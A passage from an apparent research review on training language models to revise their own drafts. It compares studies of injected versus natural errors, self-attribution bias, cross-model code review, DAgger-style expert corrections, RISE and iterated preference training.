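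### Injected errors and natural ones

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) designed the training errors themselves, so they could check how closely these matched the errors that models make on their own. They used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku.

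The models learned from step-by-step solutions. In a fifth of these, Wu and colleagues replaced one to four steps with wrong ones. In one multiplication, for example, the correct step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252, and the injected step gives 106,252, as if from a carrying error. The solution then continues with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Training rewarded the models for predicting the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

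In each test, the model continued a solution that had been cut off just after its first error. It was counted as recognising the error if it immediately admitted a mistake, and as correcting it if the step after the admission was right. Some of the errors were injected. The natural ones came from another copy of the reviser's base model, trained only on correct solutions, so they were similar to the reviser's own errors but not identical.

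| | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku: recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication: recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication: recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication: corrected | 99% | 40% |

For multiplication, Wu and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the injected errors looked nothing like natural ones. For each of 100 solutions with natural errors from each sibling, they drew 10,000 injected errors at the step where the solution had gone wrong. At least one draw matched the natural error exactly in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. In 70% of Qwen's cases, the injector had a better than 15% chance of producing the same wrong step. They did not make this check for Sudoku.

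Wu and colleagues conclude that training errors must match the model's own errors very closely, not just cover them. But drafts can differ in more than the wrong number. The injector placed errors at random steps of random problems, while natural errors occur where the arithmetic is hard for the model. Qwen's sibling model solved 92% of the multiplication problems, so most of its natural errors should come from the other 8%. Problems like these were rare in training even where the wrong number was familiar, and the error bounds depend on the ratio for the whole draft.

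This also gives a simpler reason for the drop in Qwen's corrections. Correcting an injected error requires a step that the model can usually do, while correcting a natural error requires one that its sibling has just got wrong. Qwen recognised all of the injected errors and corrected 99% of them. It recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only about half of those. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time. Raising the randomness of its sampling made no significant difference.

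The Sudoku result is harder to explain this way. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, so a model should be able to recognise a bad move even when it can't find a better one. Yet Qwen's recognition rate fell to 8%. Without a coverage check, we can't rule out that the natural Sudoku errors were of kinds the model had rarely encountered. Unfamiliarity is probably the better explanation here.

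The experimenters could have separated these two explanations with a small addition to the test, by injecting a different wrong value at the same step of the same problem for each natural error. If the model also failed to correct the injected value, the difficulty would be the step, and if it succeeded, the difficulty would be something about the natural error itself.

The training with injected errors helped little. It raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points, and on Sudoku by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. Qwen recognised so few natural Sudoku errors that its gain probably did not come from correcting them.

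### The same error in another role

The drafts in the earlier tests differed in content. Other studies keep the text identical and change only who appears to have written it. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's. Experimenters can therefore put the same wrong answer in the model's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's.

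*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests 14 open models that had no reasoning training by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the answer given is 3. The model corrects the answer when it is in the user's message, but ends its turn without correcting it when it is in the model's own turn. Tsui used three sets of errors: trivial ones like this, mistakes that GPT-4.1 had inserted into school arithmetic, and mistakes that other models had made in solving harder problems. The table gives the average share of cases in which the models reached the right answer.

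| Errors | In the user's turn | In the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui measures the gap as the share of the model's ability to correct that disappears when the error moves into its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

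The average gap was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the gap by 89.3% without any training, so the models had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Models with reasoning training had a small or negative gap. DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training, reached the right answer 56.7% of the time when the error was in its own turn. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%, about the same as the 90.8% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

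Tsui attributes the gap to training data. The typical answer in the usual instruction datasets contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", whereas a typical reasoning trace contains dozens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all of them about subjects other than mathematics, raised its accuracy on arithmetic errors in its own turn from 1.9% to 36.3%. The gap also narrowed partly because its accuracy on errors in the user's turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Still, the model learned something useful from traces in which neither the errors nor the corrections were its own.

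The size of the gap is misleading for a reviser, which always gets a new turn and usually an instruction. The model gets a new turn to react to an error in the user's turn, but after an error in its own turn it only continues a text that may already look finished, without being asked to check anything.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the same instruction to audit the reasoning in every condition. They inserted a wrong claim into the model's reasoning and, in some conditions, repeated it word for word in a message from the user, a tool or a memory store. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside sources significantly raised the rate at which the model named the claim as wrong. The largest increase in each of those 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the wrong arithmetic when it appeared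 only in its own reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when a copy also appeared as a memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped in the one model they tested this way.

However, the measure counts only explicit rejections. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. The accuracy of final answers changed by at most 17 percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes were statistically significant. With 30 problems per combination, the test could have missed a moderate effect. A related experiment found a large effect on answers. On problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim was placed in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside role.

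In all of this work, the experimenters or other models had written the errors. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied both the real and the apparent author. They had models write fixes for bugs in real software and rate whether the fixes were correct. The code appeared either in the model's own turn or in a user's message in a fresh conversation. Models rated their own faulty code too generously when it was in their own turn. The effect was much weaker when another model had written the code, even in the same position. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

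The chance that a working fix got a higher rating than a broken one was 99% in a fresh conversation, and 89% to 92% when a model rated its own code in its own turn. The tests measured ratings, not revisions, but a model that overrates a broken draft may be less likely to change it. Reasoning did not remove the effect, unlike in Tsui's results with injected errors. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers who test a model's judgment on stored examples would miss the problem.

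### Unfamiliar drafts, shared blind spots or apparent authorship

Three things could make a model worse at revising its own drafts. The drafts may contain errors unlike those it trained on. It may be bad at noticing or fixing its own errors, because whatever caused them also affects its revision. Or it may treat text as settled because the text appears to be its own.

Apparent authorship can't explain Kumar and colleagues' results on mathematics, because both kinds of draft were in the position of the model's first attempt. It also can't explain Wu and colleagues' results, because both kinds of error were in the model's own reasoning. SRPO's revisers should be largely unaffected, because they get the draft as part of the prompt both in training and in use. The effect matters most for systems that ask a model to check its work in the same conversation, and developers can avoid much of it by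 having the model check in a new conversation.

The draft's source also appears to be the smaller part of the problem when models made the errors themselves. Tsui took errors that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B reached it in 65.2% of cases when arithmetic errors were injected into the user's turn, but in only 9.9% with its own errors from ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems. Some of those problems are at olympiad level, but leaving out the hardest sources raised the figure only to 12.4%.

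A model may fail to correct its own errors because it has blind spots or because the problems are hard. Its errors are a selected sample, since they come only from problems it failed. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek was the most accurate of three models at 94% but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and Claude 29.1%. The few problems DeepSeek got wrong were probably the hardest ones. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they may also differ in their willingness to change an answer.

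The best evidence that models fail because the drafts are unfamiliar is the pair of curves from Kumar and colleagues, together with Wu and colleagues' result on Sudoku. If unfamiliarity were the whole problem, a model trained on one kind of wrong beginning should recover well from new examples of the same kind. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a small test of this. The researchers gave a copy of the model the answer and had it write corrections to partial solutions that ended in an error. They then trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on the corrections that passed a check. On held-out questions from the same collection, the models became better at predicting the corrections. But when they had to continue from an error themselves, they did worse than models trained with the standard method for the same number of updates.

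The test had only 20 to 25 held-out questions per model, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. But it does show that lowering a model's loss on corrections doesn't necessarily make the model better at correcting, even when the errors in training and testing come from the same source.

### Swapping writers and revisers

At least two models have to revise each other's drafts as well as their own to separate a bad reviser from a hard draft. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 on 116 medium- and high-difficulty programming problems. The reviser received the problem and a "submitted solution" with no author's name, and could not run the code. It then wrote a final program, which could be the draft unchanged.

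| Reviser | Repaired, of Claude's 10 wrong drafts | Repaired, of Codex's 33 wrong drafts | Spoiled, of Claude's 106 right drafts | Spoiled, of Codex's 83 right drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 26 | 3 | 5 |
| Codex | 3 | 21 | 13 | 6 |

Claude repaired 79% of Codex's wrong drafts but only 30% of its own. Codex also repaired only 30% of Claude's wrong drafts, so the ten problems Claude got wrong were apparently hard for both models. Most of the difference between Claude's two scores comes from the problems rather than from who wrote the drafts.

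In the full table, the outsider repaired 15 points more of Codex's wrong drafts than Codex did, and there was no difference on Claude's wrong drafts. Averaging the two cancels any general advantage of one model over the other and gives a rough estimate of the disadvantage of revising one's own draft, about 8 points. This estimate rests on a difference of five programs, so the true figure could well be zero. By the same calculation, the share of right drafts spoiled in revision was about 4 points lower for authors than for outsiders. Authors may therefore be a little more reluctant to change their own work, which would lead them to repair fewer wrong drafts but also to spoil fewer right ones.

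Claude may also have made little use of Codex's drafts. After Claude's revision, 89.7% of Codex's programs passed, compared with 91.4% when Claude solved the same problems without a draft. The drafts brought no visible benefit, so Claude may mostly have been solving the problems from scratch, in which case it would do well on others' mistakes but not on its own.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and several reviewers had to find the errors. Another session of Opus 4.6 did about as well as GPT-5.4, with no significant difference. Reviewing in the original conversation was also not significantly worse than reviewing in a fresh one, although some of the records behind that comparison are unreliable.

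The reviewers found partly different errors. Those found by Claude and by a reviewer from another company overlapped by 37% to 46%, compared with 52% for separate sessions of Claude. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Claude caught 42.7%. This suggests that models differ somewhat in which errors they miss. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that pair may have beaten two reviews by Claude only because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, none arose from Claude finding the task hard, so Song's test leaves out the selection effect that probably matters most for real drafts.

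How often a model spoils a correct draft can also depend on who wrote it, and models sometimes do worse on their own drafts. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested language models that correct transcripts of speech without hearing the recording. In one case, a model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". On three collections of recordings, the models spoiled 31.9%, 16.3% and 12.8% of their own error-free transcripts, compared with 18.1%, 4.0% and 13.8% of another system's. When they could also hear the recording, they no longer did worse on their own transcripts, spoiling 1.0% to 2.6% of their own error-free ones and up to 6.9% of the other system's. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the prompts differed between some conditions and the two systems' error-free transcripts may not be equally easy.

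### A control for difficulty

No study has yet tested each trained reviser on drafts from each writer, with the drafts matched for difficulty. The retrieval experiment in *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* comes closest to showing how such a control would work. It concerns programs that answer a question by searching for several passages one after another, with each search depending on the passages already found. One wrong passage can therefore lead to a bad search next, much as a bad revision can lead to another in the next round.

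*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) compares a retriever trained on correct search histories with one trained on histories that a retriever had produced. The researchers tested both on the same 1,358 histories that contained wrong passages, and then again after deleting those passages. If they had tested each retriever on its own histories, a difference in scores could have come from the difficulty of those histories as well as from the training.

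| | With the wrong passages | After deleting them | Cost of the wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct histories | 20.8% | 32.1% | 11.3 points |
| Trained on self-produced histories | 33.1% | 35.3% | 2.2 points |

Even without the wrong passages, the first retriever failed on about two thirds of these cases, so most of its failures came from hard questions. But the wrong passages also hurt its performance, and training on realistic histories removed most of that effect. With a proper control, this test therefore supports the explanation from unfamiliar inputs. It is an open question whether the explanation also holds for written drafts, since a reviser has to find the error and fix it, while a retriever only has to search well despite a bad passage.

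For revision, the experiment could start with two models of similar ability from different families, A and B. Each would come in two versions, one trained to revise A's stored drafts and one trained to revise B's. The main test set would contain only problems on which both models' original drafts were wrong. A separate set, used to measure the harm rate, would contain problems on which both drafts were right. All four revisers would then revise both models' drafts, placed in the same position in the prompt and with no author's name.

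A model sometimes fails a problem it usually solves, and a second try will then look like a successful revision. The experimenters should therefore have both models attempt every problem many times without a draft, and match the problems on these success rates. These attempts would also show the score each reviser could reach by ignoring the draft. Training changes the models too, so the trained versions should write new drafts for a final comparison with the stored ones, again on matched problems.

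The three explanations predict different results:

| If the cause is | Training on the model's own drafts | Using an equally able outsider | Moving the draft out of the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar drafts | Closes the gap | Helps only if the outsider trained on similar drafts | Has no effect |
| Shared blind spots | Helps only if it teaches what the model was missing | Closes the gap | Has no effect |
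| Apparent authorship | May help | Has no effect if the draft stays in the reviser's turn | Closes the gap |

Such a test needs about 350 wrong drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates of 30% and 40%, but Xiang and colleagues had only ten from Claude.

The revisers should include some trained on preference pairs, because none of the tests on drafts described here used a preference loss like SRPO's. The revisers that Kumar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues trained on stored or injected errors learned by imitating corrections. The models that Tsui, Xiang and Song tested had no special training in revision, except those in Tsui's small fine-tuning experiment. SRPO's loss compares two responses instead of raising the probability of one correct text. That might make a reviser attend more closely to its draft, and so make it either better at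 using unfamiliar drafts or more sensitive to how they differ from the stored ones.

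## Collecting corrections on the model's own drafts

If a reviser fails on its own drafts because it was never trained on them, the natural remedy is DAgger, in which an expert corrects the current model's drafts, the model is trained on the corrections, and the process repeats with new drafts. The DAgger theorem guarantees little over five rounds of revision, so the case for using DAgger depends on experiments.

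The expert can be a stronger model, which may repair errors that the model itself cannot. A cheaper option is to have the model write several revisions and let a checker, such as an answer key or unit tests, pick the best. But a checker can only select from what the model writes, so the hardest drafts mostly drop out of the training set. If a model has a 1% chance of fixing a certain draft, for example, 16 tries will include a correct revision only 15% of the time. A stronger model can supply corrections for these drafts, but the smaller model may be unable to learn to write them, which is the realizability problem that Zhang and colleagues describe.

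### RISE

In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of expert to train small models on mathematics problems. Their method, RISE, treats a problem as a series of attempts. The state is the problem plus the earlier attempts, the action is a new attempt, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. After each attempt, the model receives a fixed message that its answer is incorrect and that it should try again. The message is accurate during data collection, because the series stops at the first correct answer. In tests without an answer key, the model receives the message even after a correct answer.

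Llama2-7B could not follow this format at first, so it began by imitating stored series of attempts by a more capable model. RISE then works as follows:

1. The current model attempts each of the 7,473 arithmetic problems in the GSM8K training set. In the first iteration it gets one attempt per problem, and in the second up to two.
2. If it has not solved the problem, GPT-3.5 reads the attempts and writes five responses, and the answer key picks the best.
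3. Training starts again from the original model, on the data from all iterations so far.

Training raises the log-probability of each response, weighted by exp(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ sets how much rewards matter. Wrong responses still count, but less than right ones. Easy problems dominated under these weights, so Qu and colleagues subtracted the problem's average reward from each reward. A successful correction then counts for more than a success at the first attempt. If τ is 1, a response that solves the problem at the first attempt gets a weight of 1, while in a series with one wrong and one right response, the right one gets 1.65 and the wrong one 0.61.

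In the tests, each model made five attempts in a row, and a majority vote of the five answers decided the result. The table also includes a control in which the model answers the problem five separate times without seeing its earlier attempts.

| GSM8K | First attempt | Vote over five separate attempts | Vote over five successive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B after imitating stored series | 32.9% | 45.4% | 39.2% |
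| Llama2-7B after one iteration | 35.6% | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| Llama2-7B after two iterations | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B before training | 33.7% | 49.4% | 39.0% |
| Mistral-7B after one iteration | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |

After two iterations of training on its own attempts, Llama2-7B went from 37.3% on the first attempt to 55.0% after five. Most of this 17.7-point gain requires no skill at revision, since voting over separate attempts already gives 13.7 points. The change across training stages is better evidence. After training on stored series of attempts, the model did 6.2 points worse with successive attempts than with separate ones. It did 1.0 point better after one iteration on its own attempts, and 4.0 points better after two. Some of this improvement could come from the extra training, but the pattern is what we would expect if practice on its own drafts helped.

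The vote's accuracy can differ from that of the last revision, which is what a user would normally get, because the other answers can outvote a bad revision or a good one. Llama2-7B scored 68.4% when using the answer key to stop the series at the first correct answer, so in about 13% of problems the model found the right answer at some point but the vote selected a wrong one.

Qu and colleagues tracked how often a right answer turned wrong at the next attempt. For the model after one iteration, this rate fell from 12.3% at the first revision to 3.9% at the last. That is fairly low for a model that is repeatedly told it is wrong, but part of the fall comes from selection, because answers still right after several revisions tend to be on easier problems. In one case, the model correctly worked out that 25 flowers grew, repeated that answer, changed it to 35, and then went back to 25.

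RISE's training data include examples of correcting wrong answers but none of keeping right ones. Adding examples in which the model repeats a correct answer lowered the vote's accuracy from 50.7% to 46.2%, while adding examples in which it gives a different correct solution raised it slightly, to 51.1%. Qu and colleagues suspect that the duplicated text taught the model a spurious pattern. SRPO, by contrast, has a term that trains the model to keep a winning draft unchanged.

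### How much the teacher contributed

GPT-3.5 was much better at math than Llama2-7B, so Llama2-7B may simply have learned from its answers. To check this, Qu and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on GPT-3.5's correct answers without the failed attempts before them. The model scored 27.4% on the first attempt and 34.0% after five, far below RISE, so the answers alone were evidently not enough.

The self-supervised version is a harder test because it removes the teacher. The model wrote 16 responses and trained on the best. Before training, Mistral-7B scored 33.7% on its first attempt and 39.0% after five. After one iteration of training, it scored 36.8% and 39.5%. Its gain from successive attempts therefore fell from 5.3 points to 2.7, although the paper prints the second figure as 6.6. The score from voting over five separate attempts also fell, from 49.4% to 44.4%.

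Llama-3-8B did better, rising from 45.3% to 65.6% at the first attempt and from 52.5% to 73.8% after five. But its gain between the first and fifth successive attempts grew by only one point, and five separate attempts would have given it 80.7%. Self-supervision improved this model's first drafts but taught it hardly anything about revising them. Qu and colleagues were able to run only one iteration of this version, and they expect it to need several.

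### Someone else's drafts can work as well

Qu and colleagues also found that, for the first iteration, corrections of the model's own attempts gave better results than expert data alone, as the covariate-shift account predicts. The results were less clear when they trained each of the two models once on the series that began with its own attempts and once on the series that began with the other model's.

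| Trained model | Own series: first attempt | Own series: vote after five | Other's series: first attempt | Other's series: vote after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 35.6% | 50.7% | 27.1% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.3% | 59.2% | 38.2% | 62.7% |

Mistral-7B learned more from Llama2-7B's mistakes than from its own. Llama2-7B had a lower final score when it trained on Mistral-7B's mistakes than when it trained on its own, but it also started lower, and it gained more over five attempts (18.1 points compared with 15.1). Neither model gained more from revision when it trained on its own drafts.

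Qu and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a weaker model to learn from a stronger model's errors, but easy for a stronger model to learn from a weaker one's. This would explain the final scores but not the gains. Perhaps two 7-billion-parameter models make much the same mistakes in school arithmetic, so the swap hardly changed the drafts. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' view that training errors must match the model's own very closely.

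### Freezing the draft writer

A more direct approach is to keep the reviser's training procedure fixed and vary only whether the model writing the drafts is updated along with the reviser. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) does this with a method called STaSC. In each of ten iterations, a model answers 500 factual questions and then writes corrections. A program keeps the corrections that contain the reference answer when the first answer did not, and the model trains on those. The first answers come either from the original model, frozen throughout, or from the latest one. The frozen option resembles how Welleck and colleagues trained their separate corrector.

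The table gives the results for Phi3-mini, the stronger of the two small models tested. Each score is the best of the ten iterations.

| Draft writer | Each iteration trains | Drafts | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The original model | 29.4% | 35.4% |
| Frozen | The latest model | 29.4% | 37.4% |
| Changing | The original model | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| Changing | The latest model | 39.2% | 39.4% |

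Letting the writer change improved the final answers by 2 to 3 points because its first drafts were better, which also left less for revision to add. The frozen writer's drafts score exactly 29.4% on the test questions whatever the training, so the test drafts apparently came from the frozen writer too. If so, the reviser was tested only on drafts from the writer it trained with, and the gain is not evidence that training on fixed drafts hurts revision.

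The differences are small given that each score, on 500 test questions, has a standard error of about 2 points, and choosing the best of ten iterations on the test set makes them even less reliable. When the program also kept corrections that left a right answer right, the changing writer was no better overall than the frozen one. The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did not produce revisions that beat its best drafts in any of the eight settings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had all the models needed to test the mismatch by giving the newest writer's drafts to the reviser that trained on the frozen writer's drafts.

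### Corrections in the middle of a task

The largest experiments with DAgger for language models involve agents, which work on a task over many turns by running commands and reading the results. An agent's equivalent of a draft is its partly finished task. It reads what it has done so far, including its mistakes, and has to continue from there. Unlike an ordinary reviser, it gets feedback from the computer as it works.

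Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, first checked whether covariate shift occurs in such tasks. They ran students and their expert 50 times each on ten software bugs and converted the record at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content. The distance between the students' records and the expert's rose sharply between turns 10 and 30 and then kept growing, even though the students had been trained to imitate this expert. This shows that the students drifted into different situations from the expert's, but it doesn't show that they acted worse in them.

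To fix this, Lauffer and colleagues let the student start and had the expert take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug in the wrong places, and the expert then found and fixed it. They kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. They tested the trained student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

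The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of issues before this training. With 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs, it solved 39.0%, 23 more issues than with 2,000 full expert runs. Adding more expert runs to the mixture raised this to 40.0%. When the student also trained on its own turns from the corrected runs, and so learned to write the mistakes as well as the corrections, the score fell to 31.8%, losing almost all of the gain. This suggests showing a reviser its own draft but training it only on the revision, although the 7-billion-parameter student did equally well either way.

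Lauffer and colleagues found slightly better results when the expert took over later, but the earliest and latest groups differed by only eight issues. Their filter also keeps the worst of the student's own drafts out of the training set, because it drops runs that fail the tests, including those where the expert couldn't repair the student's work.

### Mixing teacher and student turns

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, a 30-billion-parameter teacher proposes an action. The agent carries out this action with probability β, and the student's action otherwise. In both cases, the student trains on the teacher's proposal. The record therefore contains some of the student's mistakes, each followed by the action the teacher proposes next.

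Teacher turns keep the run on course while still exposing the student to some of its own errors. If the student takes every turn and gets lost in the first few, the teacher spends the rest of the run advising on a hopeless situation, and the student never practices the later stages of the task. Early drafts are weak, and before training the 4-billion-parameter student submitted no solution for 47.9% of the issues.

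Li and colleagues compared this with imitating the teacher's successful runs and with on-policy distillation, where the student takes every turn. They also compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. Finally, they tried a variant in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method.

| SWE-bench Verified | 4B student | 8B student |
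|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student turns mixed | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Training on mixed runs beat the best baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or 18 and 17 of the 466 issues that would run on their system. Either difference could be chance, although two in the same direction are more convincing. The early results fit the explanation about weak drafts. After 3,000 training samples, the 4B student trained on mixed runs solved 20 of 100 issues, and the one that took every turn itself solved 13.

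The comparison with plain imitation is less even, because imitation used only 684 runs, all of which had passed the tests, while the mixed method collected 512 runs in each of five iterations and kept any that ended in a valid submission. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by letting the students act on their own and measuring the KL divergence per token between their predictions and the teacher's. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then gradually rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. The rise resembles Kumar and colleagues' curves, in which the model got worse at revising its own drafts as training on stored drafts continued.

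None of this training used records written entirely by the student. Li and colleagues lowered β, the teacher's share of turns, from 1.0 to 0.8 and then to 0.6, where it stayed, so the student never took more than 40% of the turns on average. At that rate, the student has a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row, whereas in use it takes every turn. The DAgger theorem requires the teacher's share to shrink towards zero, so it doesn't cover this schedule. The good results may mean that training on a modest number of the model's own errors is enough, or lowering β further as the student improves may bring more gains.

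### Fresh preference pairs

All these methods need someone or something that can write a good correction. SRPO needs only judgments of which of two responses is better, and developers can collect these on new responses as well as stored ones. In the usual procedure, iterated DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a preference model picks the best and the worst, and the current model trains on these pairs before writing the next set.

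*ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to SRPO with fresh drafts. It combined SRPO's loss for the reviser with DPO's loss for first drafts and trained Llama-3.1-8B, initially on stored pairs only. Llama then wrote an answer and three successive revisions for each of 5,000 new prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst of the four responses, and Llama trained on these pairs. A second iteration used 10,000 more prompts. Since three of the four responses are revisions, the training drafts could include the output of earlier rounds of revision, which SRPO's stored pairs do not.

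The table gives scores for first drafts and for the same drafts after three revisions. AlpacaEval 2.0 is the chatbot test that Pásztor and colleagues used, and its scores here are corrected for length.

| | AlpacaEval: draft | AlpacaEval: revised | GSM8K: draft | GSM8K: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO, two iterations | 34.1% | 34.5% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| ARIES, stored pairs only | 19.1% | 28.8% | 68.3% | 72.2% |
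| ARIES, one iteration | 32.7% | 50.2% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| ARIES, two iterations | 45.0% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 73.6% |

A model trained only on stored pairs gained 9.7 points on chat and 3.9 on arithmetic by revising its own answers, so the skill it learned from fixed drafts carried over to its own, as it did for summaries in SRPO. Iterated DPO, which used fresh pairs but did not train the model to revise, greatly improved first drafts, but revising those drafts brought no further gain.

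With fresh pairs, the gain from revision rose to about 17 points on chat. On arithmetic it fell to less than 2, and the same happened on harder mathematics. The prompts were general chat requests, so the model may have learned little from the new pairs about finding errors in a calculation, and better first drafts also leave less to correct. The rise on chat may also have come from the additional data and reward-model guidance in each iteration, and Zeng and colleagues did not train a comparison model on an equal number of additional stored pairs. Their revision prompt also includes an instruction to discard a poor draft and write a new answer, so the model could make a large gain without correcting anything.

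### Stored and fresh conversations

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, a study of dialogue, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) made a comparison that changes only the source of the earlier text. They trained Llama-3-8B to hold conversations of up to five turns. In stored conversations, someone other than the model wrote the earlier answers.

Their method, REFUEL, has the current model talk with a simulated user up to a random turn. The model then writes two different answers, y and y′, and continues the conversation from each to the end. A reward model scores the two finished conversations as r and r′. If s is the conversation up to that point and π_t the current model, the new model π minimises

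( (1/η) [ log π(y|s)/π_t(y|s) − log π(y′|s)/π_t(y′|s) ] − (r − r′) )²,

where η sets how far it may move. Like SRPO's loss, this fits a difference in log-probabilities to a difference in quality. But the text before the answer is new in every iteration.

Gao and colleagues also ran three older methods on both stored and fresh conversations, training only on the last answer. The answers were fresh in both cases. The bottom row compares REFUEL after two iterations with its closest counterpart that used stored conversations. Scores are win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4.

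| Method | Turn 1, stored | Turn 1, fresh | Turn 5, stored | Turn 5, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 48.4% | 46.2% | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| DPO | 56.2% | 56.8% | 48.8% | 52.4% |
| REBEL | 60.0% | 55.2% | 48.4% | 57.8% |
| REBEL on all turns / REFUEL | 58.3% | 55.2% | 54.6% | 58.6% |

At the first turn, the model has no earlier answers to read, so there can be no mismatch, and fresh conversations bring no advantage. By the fifth turn, fresh conversations are ahead with every method, by 3.6 to 9.4 points. With 500 test conversations, most of these differences could individually be due to chance, but they follow the pattern that covariate shift should produce.

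Some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the simulated user, because the models trained on fresh conversations were tested with the same user. Gao and colleagues removed this difference in a second experiment by fixing the user's questions in advance. Training on fresh conversations then raised the win rate of RLOO and REBEL by only 0.5 to 3.0 points over training on whole conversations. Dialogue also differs from revising a draft, because the earlier answer may need no correction and the next question may have little to do with it.

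### What fresh corrections cost

The expert's work is the main burden. In Li and colleagues' method, the teacher has to propose an action at every turn, so 2,560 runs of at most 100 turns could require up to 256,000 proposals. A teacher that runs on the same computers can do this, but people could not. Preference judgments take less work, yet *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) still names repeated generation and annotation as the main drawback of iterated DPO, even though it consistently beat training on stored pairs.

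A preference judgment also carries less information than a correction. Suppose the Reddit summariser writes two revisions of its summary of the first-date post, and both leave out that it was a first date. A judge can still prefer one, perhaps for its style, but neither shows the needed correction. A model's responses also become more alike as it improves. *DRIFT* (2025) cites earlier findings that the better and worse responses can become so similar that they give only a weak training signal. A correction from an expert who is better than the model would still be useful at that point.

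Drafts collected in batches also soon become outdated as the model changes. RISE, for example, trains on thousands of attempts before it collects new ones. Lauffer and colleagues note the same problem with their student turns and suggest collecting more often. *SelfCite* (2025) used three iterations of preference training to teach a model to cite its sources. Most of the improvement came in the first iteration, and the method still counts as off-policy.

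Developers must also decide whether to keep old drafts. DAgger and RISE keep them all, which protects against forgetting but leaves the training set with errors the model no longer makes. *SVSR* (2026), a method for questions about images, keeps a limited store of pairs from the current model and a teacher, and can remove outdated pairs as new ones arrive. SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method from Kumar and colleagues, keeps no such store and has the model write new drafts throughout training.

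## Reinforcement learning on the model's own drafts

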